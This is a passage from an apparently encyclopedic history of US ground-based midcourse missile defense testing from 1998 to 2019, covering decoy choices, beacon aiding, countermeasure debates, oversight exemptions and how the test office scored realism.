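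Critics, including Postol, said the Pentagon had "dumbed down" the tests to hide the kill vehicle's weakness. GAO gave other reasons for simplifying them. A panel under Larry Welch, a retired general, had reported in February 1998 that no US program could yet reliably destroy a warhead by collision. It advised the programs to hit simple targets before attempting targets among decoys. The Ballistic Missile Defense Organization kept one balloon, although the panel had wanted none in the first tests.

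The program office and its contractors disagreed about reducing the number of objects in the test. Raytheon, which built the kill vehicle, wanted to keep all nine and was confident it could find the warhead among them. One senior official also objected to the reduction because she thought the system needed a more complete test. Boeing and TRW recommended four objects: the warhead, the large balloon and the two small ones. They pointed out that the medium balloons were old and unreliable, and that one had only partly inflated in the 1997 flight.

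Raytheon's position is evidence against a simple cover-up, since the company with the most to lose from a failed discrimination test was asking for a harder one. But part of its reason was that the original set would require no changes to its software, which suggests that it considered familiarity with the objects more important than their number. Boeing warned that the risk of missing the warhead would rise significantly if the objects did not deploy as expected. This also supports the critics' technical point, because a defense cannot rely on an attacker's balloons inflating properly. The published record does not establish why the program manager chose the large balloon, but as a result of that choice, no object known to be as bright as the warhead flew in IFT-3 to IFT-9.

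### Why more balloons did not make a harder choice

If two balloons have the same coating and temperature, the larger one is brighter in proportion to its cross-section, and therefore to the square of its diameter. The 2.2-meter balloon was six times as bright as the warhead, so a balloon d meters across would have a brightness, relative to the warhead, of

6 × (d / 2.2)².

By this formula, the 1.7-meter balloon is 3.6 times as bright as the warhead, and the 0.6-meter balloons are 0.45 times as bright. The second result agrees with the figures from the 1997 flight, in which the small balloons were a third to half as bright as the warhead. A balloon would match the warhead's brightness at a diameter of 2.2 / √6, or about 0.9 meters. Wright and Gronlund infer that this was roughly the diameter of the medium balloons that the program had dropped.

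In the first tests the warhead was the dimmest object in the group. IFT-8 added two dimmer ones, so choosing the faintest point of light would no longer have worked. But the kill vehicle did not rely on that rule, and it had a predicted brightness for each object. The next brighter object was still about three times as bright as the warhead, and the next dimmer one was less than half as bright.

The Missile Defense Agency, as it was named in 2002, said that the small balloons would "further stress" the kill vehicle and the radar. Jacques Gansler, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Clinton, agreed that they would make discrimination more complex. Philip Coyle, the former head of the operational test office, called the balloons unsophisticated, although he thought they might resemble the warhead from some angles if they were about the same size. These statements are compatible with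 Wright and Gronlund's conclusion. Five objects give the software more to track than three, but the added objects did not look like the warhead. *Wolfowitz Says Missile Defense Shows "Impressive Success"* (2002), an AFP report, quoted Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz that weekend praising the program's "quite impressive success." He also conceded that IFT-8 was not a realistic test and that its decoys were not as good as those the system would face later.

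Officials and critics drew different conclusions from the first hit, in IFT-3. A navigation fault left the kill vehicle pointing the wrong way, and its sensor at first detected the bright balloon but not the warhead. The software identified the balloon as a decoy, the warhead then came into view, and the kill vehicle hit it. In a briefing transcribed by the US government news service Washington File (*Pentagon Special Briefing on NMD Technology, Mission*, 2000), Gansler described this as a first demonstration of discrimination. Gronlund and colleagues said the balloon had acted as a beacon instead of a decoy, because it led the kill vehicle to the warhead.

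The operational test office thought the kill vehicle would probably have found the upper stage, and then the warhead, without the balloon. But the software was able to recognize the balloon with no warhead in view for comparison only because the engineers had already given it a description of that balloon.

### The beacon on the warhead

The mock warhead also carried devices that reported its position. In IFT-3 and IFT-4 the main one was a GPS receiver. From IFT-5 it was a C-band beacon, which answers signals from a ground radar. As in the 1984 test, the dispute was about what the beacon had done for the interceptor.

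Kadish explained the beacon's purpose before IFT-5. The target flew from California toward Kwajalein Atoll, so the early-warning radar in California was behind it and badly placed to track it in midcourse. A radar in Hawaii had a better position but was too weak to detect such a small warhead without the beacon. The program also needed to know the warhead's location for safety and to compare the system's measurements with the warhead's true path afterward. Kadish said that the beacon did not help the kill vehicle find the target.

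The timeline of IFT-6, published by the Pentagon and reproduced by Gronlund and colleagues, shows where the beacon entered the process.

| Time after target launch (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:38 | The Hawaii radar, following the beacon, sends the target's position to the computers at Kwajalein. |
| 16:53 | A prototype high-resolution radar at Kwajalein detects the group of objects. |
| 18:28 | The Kwajalein radar detects the mock warhead. |
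| 21:34 | The interceptor takes off, using data from the Hawaii radar. |
| 25:03 and 27:30 | The kill vehicle receives corrections based on data from the Kwajalein radar. |
| 28:08 | The kill vehicle's own sensor detects the objects. |
| 29:42 | The kill vehicle hits the warhead. |

Kadish was therefore right that the kill vehicle did not home on the beacon. But the beacon data determined where the interceptor was aimed. According to Gronlund and colleagues, who cite a private communication, the predicted collision point was only 400 meters from the actual one. The objects were kilometers apart, so the program had aimed at the warhead and not just at the group. When the kill vehicle began looking for its target from 700 kilometers away, its one-degree field of view was 12 kilometers wide. It already had the warhead's expected position and needed little steering to reach it.

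In an attack, the radars might not identify the warhead before the interceptor launches. The interceptor would then have to fly toward a group of objects that might be tens of kilometers across, and the kill vehicle would have to steer much farther to reach the warhead. IFT-6 tested the easier case, in which the defense knows early which object is the warhead.

The program's use of the Hawaii data remains puzzling, because the Kwajalein radar had been tracking the warhead for three minutes when the interceptor took off. Gronlund and colleagues suggest that the launch plan may have had to be ready earlier, or that the program did not trust its new radar. Officials said that their software could not yet plan a launch from data on a whole group of objects. They expected it to be able to in about a year, and to stop using the beacon then. This explains why they did not use the California radar,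 which could follow only the group, but it does not explain why they passed over the Kwajalein radar.

### The same path, at the same time of day

The first tests were also alike in most other respects. Each target flew about 7,500 kilometers from Vandenberg toward Kwajalein. The interceptor took off from the atoll some 20 minutes later and was to meet the target about 700 kilometers away, at an altitude of 230 kilometers. According to the local launch times listed by Lewis and Grego, every interceptor from IFT-3 to IFT-9 took off between 2:22 and 4:39 p.m., which put the Sun behind the kill vehicle as it approached. IFT-10 was the first night launch, at 8:46 p.m., but its kill vehicle never began searching for the target.

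The intended three-stage rocket was behind schedule, so the program used a slower two-stage substitute that reached 2.2 kilometers per second instead of 7 or 8. The kill vehicle and the warhead therefore approached each other at 7.4 kilometers per second, about half the highest speed expected in an attack. A kill vehicle that detects its target 700 kilometers away has 95 seconds before impact at that speed, but less than 50 seconds at twice the speed.

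Gronlund and colleagues asked why the program had not used a faster substitute rocket. Safety was at least part of the reason. Gansler said the program had to keep debris out of orbit and away from fishermen in the Pacific, and Kadish said even the slower rocket had to waste energy in a special maneuver to stay inside the test range. These are good reasons to run the test slowly, but the result is still not evidence about faster interceptions.

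In IFT-6 the objects were roughly in line with the approaching kill vehicle, which also gave it more time with both in view. Thirty seconds before impact, the balloon was 5.6 kilometers from the warhead but appeared to be only about one kilometer from it. The sensor's field of view was one degree, so it could keep both objects in view until it was about 60 kilometers away, eight seconds before impact. If the kill vehicle had approached from the side, it would have lost sight of one of them at about 300 kilometers, 40 seconds before impact, unless it kept turning back and forth between them.

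Finally, the mock warhead spun steadily around its long axis, which kept it from tumbling and gave the sensor a fairly constant signal. Spinning is realistic for an accurate warhead because it steadies the warhead as it enters the atmosphere. Wright argues that a North Korean warhead would be more likely to wobble or tumble, and that North Korea could make it tumble on purpose with little disadvantage, since its missiles were not expected to be accurate.

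A Pentagon plan from May 2000 included tests against a tumbling warhead, though with only round balloons as decoys. In the first of these tests, the balloons were to have plain surfaces, so they would hardly have flickered. The tumbling warhead would have been harder to hit, but its flicker would have made it easy to identify.

### Why a missile builder could also build disguises

Sessler and colleagues, a group of 11 physicists and engineers, started from the Pentagon's assumption that a country such as North Korea might soon build a long-range missile and a nuclear warhead. Such a country would have engineers with years of experience, and it would know from the newspapers that the United States was building a defense. Because the attacker would move second, it could design its countermeasures around that defense, and many effective countermeasures require less advanced technology than the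 missile. They concluded that any country able to attack the United States with such a missile could also disguise its warhead.

They examined three methods in detail:

- **Many small warheads.** An attacker using a biological or chemical weapon could divide it among a hundred or more bomblets and release them soon after the missile's engines stopped. The defense would not have enough interceptors, and the attacker would have a reason to use bomblets even without a defense, because they spread the agent more effectively.
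- **A warhead in a balloon.** For anti-simulation, the attacker could use balloons of metal-coated plastic. Paint would change how warm each balloon became in sunlight, so the attacker could control the temperatures that the infrared sensors measured.
- **A cold shroud.** The attacker could cover the warhead with a shroud cooled by liquid nitrogen, which would reduce the infrared radiation it gave off by a factor of at least one million.

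Detection range varies with the square root of brightness, so a millionfold reduction in brightness cuts the range a thousandfold. A sensor that could detect an ordinary warhead at 700 kilometers would detect the shrouded one at 700 meters, a tenth of a second before impact at the speed of the early tests. This calculation covers only the radiation the warhead emits. The sensor might still detect sunlight or the Earth's warmth reflected from the shroud, so the attacker would also have to consider the shroud's angle and the time of day.

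The argument does not depend on any flaw in the kill vehicle. According to the Nautilus Institute's summary, *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, the authors assumed that every part of the defense worked as well as the laws of physics allow, including that it could "hit a bullet with a bullet." They also gave the defense every radar and satellite planned for 2010 or later. Further hits on an undisguised warhead therefore could not refute their argument.

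They proposed a different kind of test, in which an independent team would build the best countermeasures that a new missile power could manage, and the program would face them without knowing their characteristics in advance. The Pentagon already had teams that designed countermeasures, but the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization controlled their budgets. The proposal also called for moving this work to another technical agency, because an organization has little incentive to pay for showing that its own product fails.

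### The program's reply

The program's main answer was that it had to "walk before we run," as Kadish told the Senate in June 2000. Hitting a warhead at several kilometers per second was already difficult. With few variables in a test, engineers could find the cause of a failure and correct it. The program would add more difficult decoys once it could hit a simple target. Meanwhile, it was collecting data on more complicated groups of objects in flights without an interception attempt, one of which put 22 objects in front of the radar. Kadish also promised longer ranges, higher speeds and night tests.

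Officials also disputed the threat from countermeasures. Kadish thought they were hard to develop and told Congress that by 2005 "we would see no decoys," or probably none, as Boese reported in *Pentagon Defends NMD Plans Amid Growing Skepticism* (2000). In a speech quoted by International Information Programs, a US government information service, he complained that critics credited poor countries with countermeasures they had tested little or not at all, while faulting an American program that did test. He added that critics concentrated on the kill vehicle and neglected the radars and satellites that would help it. He could not explain publicly how the system would handle decoys, he said, because the information was secret. Gansler said that if the defense could not tell a warhead from a decoy, "we'll shoot them both down."

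Starting with simple tests made sense, as the failures show. A cooling line and a faulty separation ruined three of the eight flights, and more decoys would have taught the engineers nothing about either problem. Gronlund and colleagues accepted that repeating one easy scenario could be justified at this stage. They objected to the slow approach and the precise aiming data because these made the collision easier, and the collision was what the program said it was testing. By their reasoning, the flights proved that a kill vehicle could hit a warhead, but not that it could do so at the speeds and with the steering that an attack would require.

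The program's other answers are weaker. Shooting at everything works against one warhead and one decoy, but not against dozens of balloons. The complaint that critics neglected radars and satellites may apply to Postol, who analyzed only an infrared sensor, but not to Sessler and colleagues, who included them. Secrecy may have been necessary, but it meant outsiders could not judge the answer. The Welch panel had better access, and Gansler reported its view that the design had the inherent capability to handle more sophisticated decoys if the Pentagon spent the extra money and effort, but this was a judgment about the system's potential rather than a test result.

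Whether a new missile power would use good disguises was harder to settle. Kadish could point to his program's balloons, which had twice failed to inflate properly, as evidence that even simple decoys are difficult. But an attacker who hides the warhead in one of many balloons does not need them all to be perfect, and a misshapen balloon may present the defense with another unexpected object. Gansler, who defended the program at the same time, said it was "quite easy to generate decoys" in midcourse and that the offense clearly had the advantage. His assessment is hard to reconcile with Kadish's forecast that there would be no decoys at all.

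Some supporters made claims that went well beyond what a policy of starting with simple tests could justify. Before IFT-3, the program manager, William Nance, described its single balloon and mock warhead as "more than representative" of what a hostile state might use. After IFT-6, Senator Trent Lott said that the system "does work," and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited "undeniable evidence" that missile defense was technologically possible. The Heritage claim is defensible if it means only that one object can hit another in space, but Nance's is not, because IFT-3 used no disguise and the engineers knew every object in advance. By August 2001, Nance was telling reporters that "these are not stressing discrimination tests."

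In 2002 Kadish said that the tests had proved the hit-to-kill method but had not settled whether the system could work reliably, or whether it could do so against countermeasures, according to DVIDS, a Pentagon media service. This was a fair description of the evidence, but outsiders were about to lose much of their ability to check either point. At the Department of Defense's *Lt. Gen Kadish Special Briefing on Missile Defense* in June 2002, a reporter asked him to explain a three-week-old decision to stop releasing information about the countermeasures used in tests, even after the tests were over. The Pentagon had already kept the operational test office's critical August 2000 report from Congress for more than eight months, according to the Arms Control Association's *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology*.

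Coyle, whose office had written that report, said there was "nothing wrong with the limited testing program" as long as the Pentagon bought and deployed the system no faster than it tested it. According to the Arms Control Association, he implied that the Pentagon was not meeting that condition.

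## Deployment before operational testing, 2002 to 2009

In 2000 deploying a national missile defense depended, at least formally, on test results. One of the Pentagon's criteria was two successful interceptions, and the program had achieved one. Coyle's office concluded that the results justified further development but not deployment. On September 1 President Clinton postponed the decision, saying he lacked "enough confidence in the technology," according to the Arms Control Association.

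On December 16, 2002, five days after IFT-10 failed, President George W. Bush directed the Pentagon to begin fielding a defense in 2004. The plan published by SpaceNews called for up to 20 ground-based interceptors in 2004 and 2005, with no final design, so that the Pentagon could keep improving the system. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld called it "a very preliminary, modest capability." Under the earlier schedule, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the program would have made 24 developmental interception attempts by the end of 2006 and started operational testing in 2007.

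The decision weakened the operational test office. Until then, its director could hope to delay deployment by showing that the tests were inadequate. Afterward, anyone who wanted harder tests had to persuade the Missile Defense Agency to run them either before a fixed deadline or after the interceptors were in their silos.

### The ordinary rules and the exemption

A major weapon program normally has to pass several checks. Military commanders write an operational requirements document, which states what the weapon must do. When full development begins, the managers set baselines for cost, schedule and performance and report any departure from them. Later, an independent test organization runs operational tests under a plan that DOT&E has approved. DOT&E then reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress before the Pentagon decides on full-rate production.

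The law requires these tests before the production decision, not before deployment. A program may build a small number of weapons at a low rate before that decision. The ordinary rules would therefore have allowed a few early interceptors but required an independent test before the Pentagon bought them in quantity.

Rumsfeld had lifted many of these rules for missile defense in a memo of January 2, 2002, which also created the Missile Defense Agency. POGO's *Big Dreams Still Need Oversight* says the memo replaced the requirements documents with a "capabilities-based" approach, in which the agency would build what technology allowed and improve it later. The agency's director also gained authority over all testing before production. The agency would not have to report on schedules and costs, and DOT&E would not oversee many of its tests, according to Government Executive's *Oversight of missile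 defense agency reduced* (2002). Kadish (2002) told Congress that one aim was to use prototypes and test equipment "to provide early capability, if necessary."

The Pentagon now treated all of missile defense as a single research program that would deliver equipment in two-year "blocks." A block would enter the normal process, and the Pentagon would appoint an independent organization to test it, only when the agency handed it to a military service for production. Putting the first interceptors on alert did not count as a handover. GAO observed that a full-rate production decision might never come.

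The director could therefore decide what to test, against which targets and when. He could also change the goals used to judge the program. Between two annual budgets, the agency raised the cost of the first block from $6.24 billion to $7.36 billion and cut the planned number of ship-based interceptors from 20 to 9. In its stated performance goals, the agency did not specify how many decoys, or what kind, it had assumed an enemy would use. The director still had authority over testing in 2014. GAO recommended that year that the agency retest the interceptor then in service, but the Pentagon disagreed and left the choice to the director, according to GAO's *Mixed Progress in Achieving Acquisition Goals and Improving Accountability*.

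Thomas Christie, who succeeded Coyle as head of the operational test office, kept his legal right of access to test data but had to negotiate for it piece by piece, according to POGO. He told a Senate subcommittee in March 2002 that his office had "backed away" from some of its involvement during the reorganization, but that he expected to be able to do his job in the end. Some evidence favors the agency. In 2006 the Department of Defense's inspector general examined five allegations about how the agency set its goals, including one that it had disregarded the services' earlier requirements, and substantiated none of them.

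### What Coyle asked for

Coyle's report of August 2000 contained 50 recommendations: 20 on flight tests, 13 on ground tests, 12 on discrimination and five on spare parts and performance requirements. Several were meant to introduce surprise into the tests. Once operational testing began, Coyle wanted the program to stop rehearsing engagements with advance knowledge of the objects, the path and the launch time. He wanted some information withheld in developmental tests too. He proposed a "pop quiz" in which the radar would face several decoys that imitated the warhead's radar signature, without being given a detailed description of them. He also wanted to use decoys from the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, a Pentagon-funded team of young engineers and officers who worked only from open literature and commercial parts.

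In a February 2004 report, GAO compared these requests with the agency's plans. The last column of the table relies mainly on Lewis and Grego's list of flights.

| What Coyle asked for in 2000 | What the agency planned by early 2004 | What the program flew from 2004 to 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| No rehearsed engagements in operational tests, and some surprise in developmental ones | No unrehearsed or unscripted flights | Developmental tests only |
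| No large balloon; decoys that imitate the warhead; a tumbling warhead | Analysis, but no interception tests against such countermeasures through fiscal 2007 | No decoys in 2006 or 2007; balloons that failed to deploy in 2008 |
| At least two interceptors against two warheads at once | One such test in fiscal 2007 | None |
| Faster interceptions on new paths | Targets from Alaska, interceptors from California, five new interception areas | Interceptors from California, starting in 2006 |
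| Times of day and weather that strain the sensors | Simulation of severe weather | Three completed flights, all launched between 10:39 a.m. and 1:18 p.m. |

The agency was most willing to address the limits of its test range. Christie's office welcomed the new launch sites, which allowed longer and faster flights, though the program would have used only one of the five new areas by September 2004. The agency was less willing to test without advance knowledge. It planned four radar flights expected to include a "pop quiz" but had scheduled no such test for the kill vehicle.

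The omission was important because the kill vehicle would have to make the final choice between the warhead and any decoys. The first system's two main radars, Cobra Dane in the Aleutian Islands and an upgraded early-warning radar in California, could classify debris as harmless but would classify a replica of the warhead as a threat. In 2000 the program had planned to introduce balloons that matched parts of the warhead's signature in IFT-9. But IFT-9 flew in October 2002 with the same combination of large and small balloons as IFT-8.

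Ground tests might have made up for some of this. Coyle wanted the program to put a real kill vehicle in a vacuum chamber and project simulated warheads and decoys onto its sensor. The agency had begun work on such a facility in Tennessee, then postponed the testing to pay for other things. It also disagreed with Coyle's request for a fully validated simulation of the whole system and regarded such a simulation as one tool among many.

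The number of flight tests also fell. The 2000 schedule called for 19 interception attempts through fiscal 2005, including three operational tests. By early 2004 the agency planned 12 attempts and no operational tests. It made ten attempts, and the interceptor failed to launch in two of them.

### What GAO and Congress asked for

Kadish (2003), in *Missile Defense Program and Fiscal Year 2004 Budget*, told a Senate subcommittee that the program was "far enough along to do operationally realistic testing in an integrated way." He probably meant tests that used more of the real equipment together. GAO used the term more strictly, to mean tests that an independent organization planned and in which operators would face conditions they did not expect.

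In April 2004 GAO recommended that the Pentagon appoint an organization to run operational tests of every block it fielded, let DOT&E approve the test plans, and have DOT&E report the results to the defense secretary and Congress. GAO acknowledged that there might not be time for this before the interceptors went on alert and suggested testing them afterward. The Pentagon rejected all three recommendations, replying that no law required operational tests of developmental equipment, that DOT&E was not allowed to approve plans for developmental tests, and that DOT&E already reported every year.

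The first two answers depended on how the Pentagon classified its equipment. Although the interceptors were meant to stop a real attack, as long as the Pentagon called them developmental, it could call their tests developmental too, and DOT&E could not approve the test plans. GAO answered that a realistic test of a fielded weapon would meet the legal definition of an operational test. In a partial concession, the Pentagon said that the services' test teams were adding operational objectives to developmental flights and that DOT&E approved those parts of the plans. GAO considered this insufficient because the agency would still script the tests.

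The defense act that Congress passed in November 2003 contained sections on "enhanced flexibility" for missile defense and on fielding it, but it also required DOT&E to show the defense committees its plans for testing the system's effectiveness. Congress repealed that requirement in 2014, according to the U.S. Code.

The *Ronald W. Reagan National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2005*, which Congress passed in October 2004, required the Pentagon to set criteria for operationally realistic tests and to conduct a test that met them by October 1, 2005. GMD made no interception attempt between February 2005 and September 2006, so the Pentagon did not meet the deadline with a GMD interception, though the Act's wording allowed tests of other parts of missile defense. The U.S. Code now requires a GMD flight test every fiscal year, with exceptions, but a flight that only validates a technical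 improvement can satisfy the requirement.

### The flights of 2004 to 2008

The agency had hoped to have ten interceptors in place by the end of September 2004, but in April GAO expected five. The program had not flight-tested any component in the form it was about to field, and it had no plans to include Cobra Dane in a flight test before the deadline. The agency nevertheless predicted "with confidence," in GAO's words, that the system would protect the whole country against a limited attack from Northeast Asia. The agency based that prediction on analysis and simulation, and GAO judged that it did not yet have the flight data to support the prediction.

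| Test | Date | Result | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFT-13C | December 15, 2004 | Interceptor did not launch | |
| IFT-14 | February 14, 2005 | Interceptor did not launch | |
| FTG-02 | September 1, 2006 | Glancing blow | None |
| FTG-03 | May 25, 2007 | Target failed; agency did not launch the interceptor | |
| FTG-03a | September 28, 2007 | Hit | None |
| FTG-05 | December 5, 2008 | Hit | Balloons failed to deploy |

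The first two attempts did not show whether the system could intercept a target, and both interceptors carried the old prototype kill vehicle. The kill vehicle that the agency had put into service, CE-I, did not attempt an interception until FTG-02, 23 months after the fielding deadline.

Lewis and Grego do not count FTG-03 as an attempt, which is fair, since the interceptor had nothing to hit. But Coyle had foreseen the problem and recommended keeping a second target ready at the launch site. The agency, which had told GAO that spares could be expensive, needed four months to repeat the test.

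The later flights were more realistic than those of 1999 to 2002 because they used interceptors built like the ones in service, but they were easier because the kill vehicle faced no decoys. FTG-02 and FTG-03a included none, and the balloons planned for FTG-05, a $210 million flight, did not deploy. No GMD kill vehicle had to distinguish a warhead from a decoy in the six years after IFT-9 in October 2002, and by the end of 2008 the CE-I design had never done so in an interception test. The agency's plans through fiscal 2007 also left out the tumbling warhead that Coyle had recommended.

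### How to score a glancing blow

The Missile Defense Agency counts the glancing blow in FTG-02 as a hit and a success, while DOT&E scores the flight as "no kill." Both scores are accurate, because the interceptor hit the target but would not have destroyed the warhead.

An engineer could reasonably call the flight a success, because a new kill vehicle on a new rocket had found its target and steered into it at several kilometers per second. But a system meant to protect a city fails if the warhead survives the collision. The agency's own definition of effectiveness supports this stricter reading, since it defined the probability of engagement success as the chance that the system "hits, damages, and kills" a missile or warhead.

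A direct hit in a flight test does not by itself show that the interceptor would destroy a real warhead. According to GAO, the agency had no plans for flight tests against targets built like real enemy warheads to see whether an interceptor could destroy them. The agency recorded where the kill vehicle struck and used simulations based on ground experiments to determine whether the impact was lethal.

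The definition of success had a large effect on the record because there were so few flights. At the end of 2008 the CE-I kill vehicle had three successes in three attempts by the agency's count, but two in three if a success requires a kill. If the attempts were independent and each had the same probability of success, p, the probability of three successes in a row is p³, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.37. The probability of at least two successes in three is 3p² − 2p³, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.14. So even the perfect record was compatible with a system that failed more often than it worked, and the stricter count was compatible with one that worked one time in seven. Over the whole history of GMD the definition makes less difference, with 12 successes in 20 attempts by the agency's count and 11 by the stricter one.

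### The case for early fielding

The Pentagon made its case in a letter to GAO in June 2003. It could follow Coyle's advice and wait several years, "albeit with more confidence in the initial fielding," or it could field what was achievable much sooner, state its limits openly, and improve it in service. One limit it acknowledged was that the system would have "only modest ability to discriminate relatively simple decoys."

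There were good reasons to deploy the system before testing was complete. In 2002 the United States had no weapon that could stop even one long-range missile, and officials expected the threat from countries such as North Korea to grow. If an attack came before testing was finished, an interceptor with an even chance of working would be much better than none. Deployment also lets crews train on the equipment and exposes practical faults. Some supporters had never accepted that flight tests should decide whether to deploy. The Heritage Foundation's *National Missile Defense*, congressional testimony given after IFT-5 failed, describes this disagreement.

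Nobody had measured how likely the interceptors were to work. The Pentagon promised to field the system "while fully understanding and characterizing the known limitations." That would have required flights against the simple decoys that the Missile Defense Agency kept out of its plans. Officials also called the equipment a test bed, but the interceptors in Alaska and the Cobra Dane radar were not due to take part in interception tests until after September 2007.

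The Pentagon said future weapons would solve the decoy problem by destroying missiles in the boost phase, before they could release them. GAO replied that nobody had demonstrated this. One of the two boost-phase projects, the Airborne Laser, exceeded its budget by $242 million in fiscal 2003 alone, and neither project entered service.

### What critics said it would cost

In July 2004 the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* called on the agency to halt deployment until the system had passed operationally realistic tests. It predicted, based on the group's earlier analysis of countermeasures, that the system would be "ineffective against a real attack." The lack of realistic tests could not support that prediction, because it left the system's effectiveness unknown.

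Other critics expected high repair bills. POGO recalled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that the Army developed with little oversight to save time. The Army ordered 146 of them in 1982 and 1983, although early trials had shown that the gun could not reliably find or hit its targets. The Pentagon canceled it in 1985 after spending more than $1 billion. The Air Force took delivery of more than half of its B-1B bombers before it began testing their defensive electronics, which interfered with the plane's own jamming equipment. Upgrades to the bomber cost an estimated $11 billion or more. POGO chose cases that had gone badly. The B-1B stayed in service, so its history also shows that the military can repair a weapon after fielding it, although repairs are expensive because every copy has the same fault.

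Part of the steering system in the ship-based missile defense program's interceptor failed in a June 2003 test, but officials did not expect to change the design for the first five missiles, which they considered adequate for the threats of the next two years. GMD took a larger risk. According to *US Missile Defense* (Grego, 2016), nearly all of the 30 interceptors in service by 2016 had entered their silos before their design first intercepted a target. If a later test exposed a fault, the agency would have to modify each interceptor or leave the fault in place.

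Early fielding also reduced the influence of bad results. GAO expected only five interceptors by September 2004, and nearly all the rest arrived before a test succeeded, so the two failed launches cannot have stopped deliveries for long. In 2000, by contrast, a failure had helped persuade the president to delay deployment. Grego adds that leaders who overestimate the country's protection may take more risks or put less effort into diplomacy.

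By February 2009 the Missile Defense Agency had spent about $56 billion on all its missile defense programs, according to GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2009). A year earlier GAO had found that the agency's flexibility sped up deployment but made the agency less accountable, as quoted in Via Satellite's *GAO* (2008). The tests were still too unrealistic for DOT&E to determine whether the missile defense system was "suitable and effective for battle." DOT&E later began scoring flights for realism.

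## Failures, successes and larger claims, 2010 to 2019

In January 2010 the Missile Defense Agency first tried to intercept a target with the CE-II, a new version of GMD's kill vehicle. It had already begun putting CE-II interceptors into silos in fiscal 2009. The attempt failed, as did a repeat in December 2010 and a test of the older CE-I in 2013. The next three attempts succeeded. The costs in the table come from Lewis and Grego, who caution that the figures may leave out later expenses such as data analysis and failure reviews.

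| Test | Date | Kill vehicle | Result | Other objects near the mock warhead | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTG-06 | January 31, 2010 | CE-II | Miss | Not listed | $236 or $310 |
| FTG-06a | December 15, 2010 | CE-II | Miss | Not listed | $360 |
| FTG-07 | July 5, 2013 | CE-I | Miss | Not listed | $214 |
| FTG-06b | June 22, 2014 | CE-II | Hit | Two balloons, final rocket stage | $269 |
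| FTG-15 | May 30, 2017 | CE-II Block I | Hit | Final rocket stage, probably one small balloon | $244 |
| FTG-11 | March 25, 2019 | CE-II Block I, then CE-II | Two hits | Countermeasures, details not published | $210 |

### Faults that earlier flights had missed

In the January test, FTG-06, the kill vehicle failed because workers had left out a lockwire when they built it, according to Grego (2014), in *Comments on the Ground-Based Midcourse Missile Defense Test Record*. The program's large floating radar also performed poorly. When the agency flew nearly the same test again in December, a design fault let vibration from the kill vehicle's thrusters upset its inertial guidance system, which tracks the vehicle's motion, and it missed in the final seconds. Grego points out that the January kill vehicle would presumably have had the same trouble if it had flown long enough, so the missing lockwire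 had hidden a more serious problem.

In the failed 2013 test, FTG-07, a battery leaked electrolyte during the flight. The leak shifted the voltage, which shut down the flight computer, and the kill vehicle never separated from its rocket, according to DOT&E's *2014 Assessment of the Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* (2015). By the agency's count, the CE-I had hit its target in all three earlier attempts. Grego attributes the different result to FTG-07's more demanding conditions, which exposed a weakness the earlier flights had not. The agency wrote software that restarts the computer after a voltage shift and installed it on every CE-I in service.

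J. Michael Gilmore, then head of the operational test office, wanted proof that the repair worked. Gilmore (2015) told a Senate subcommittee that the agency should fly the CE-I again as soon as feasible. By the end of 2019 the agency had not attempted another interception with a CE-I, although 20 of the 44 interceptors in service carried one. GAO noted in June 2019 that no two of those 20 had the same configuration, so even a successful retest would have been limited evidence about the other 19.

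FTG-06b, the 2014 success, confirmed the repair of the CE-II's guidance system. The agency had suspended deliveries of new interceptors until such a test succeeded, according to Mostly Missile Defense (2013), a blog by George Lewis, who also co-wrote the list of flights. But the kill vehicle in FTG-06b had specially screened batteries and new mounting hardware and firmware for its guidance unit, all of which interceptors then in service lacked. This was a sensible way to test a repair, but DOT&E could not use some of the data to judge the interceptors on alert.

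### How the test office scored realism

After Congress ordered operationally realistic testing in 2004, DOT&E and the Missile Defense Agency agreed on nine criteria for it. The table shows how many of the four GMD interception tests from 2010 to 2014 fully met each criterion.

| Criterion | What it requires | GMD tests that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor | Representative of those in service, apart from safety and recording equipment | 3 of 4 |
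| Target | Path, appearance and complexity like those of a real threat | 0 of 4 |
| Complex countermeasures | Target motion and devices meant to defeat the defense | 0 of 4 |
| Sensors | The sensors that the defense would use | 0 of 4 |
| Fire-control software | A fully tested and certified version | 4 of 4 |
| Procedures | The tactics that crews would use | 1 of 4 |
| Crews | Trained military operators in realistic scenarios | 3 of 4 |
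| Unannounced launch | Minimal scripting, with less advance information for the defenders | 3 of 4 |
| End-to-end test | Real equipment throughout, with few artificial aids | 1 of 4 |

The four tests together met 15 of 36 possible criteria, or 42 percent, and none met more than five. Drawing on several years of these assessments, GAO reported that GMD tests averaged less than 50 percent. Tests of the Standard Missile-3 (SM-3), a ship-based interceptor for shorter-range missiles, averaged more than 70 percent.

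The percentages give every criterion the same weight, so a test with no complex countermeasures can still score 89 percent. THAAD, an Army system against shorter-range missiles, got that score in all four of its tests. None of the 32 tests that DOT&E scored in those years, for any system, included complex countermeasures, so the SM-3's higher score reflects more realistic targets, sensors and procedures.

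The scores also weaken the critics' description of GMD tests as scripted. Three of the four tests met the criterion for an unannounced launch, and all three failed. DOT&E did not apply the criterion to the fourth, FTG-06b, because it was a developmental test. The lack of warning did not cause the failures, since a crew that knew the launch time could not have stopped a battery from leaking. The crews in those three tests had less advance information than a fully scripted test would have given them, though the engineers still knew the target because the program had supplied it.

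DOT&E also rated each system on a scale from 1 (a concept studied on paper or in a laboratory) to 6 (a capability proven across all the conditions it was designed for). GMD was at level 3, which by DOT&E's definition is not enough to demonstrate an operationally useful defense. In the same report, DOT&E wrote that GMD had demonstrated a capability against small numbers of simple missiles. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless "capability" means only that the system had worked in some tests.

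GMD also flew less often than the SM-3. It averaged less than one interception test a year from 2006 to 2019, by GAO's count, while the SM-3 averaged two and a half. Gilmore defended the slow pace, saying that engineers needed time to analyze each flight, correct the faults and plan the next test, and that a faster schedule would require more skilled staff and more test facilities. He did not expect enough data for a rigorous estimate of GMD's effectiveness until about 2020.

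### An "exact replica"

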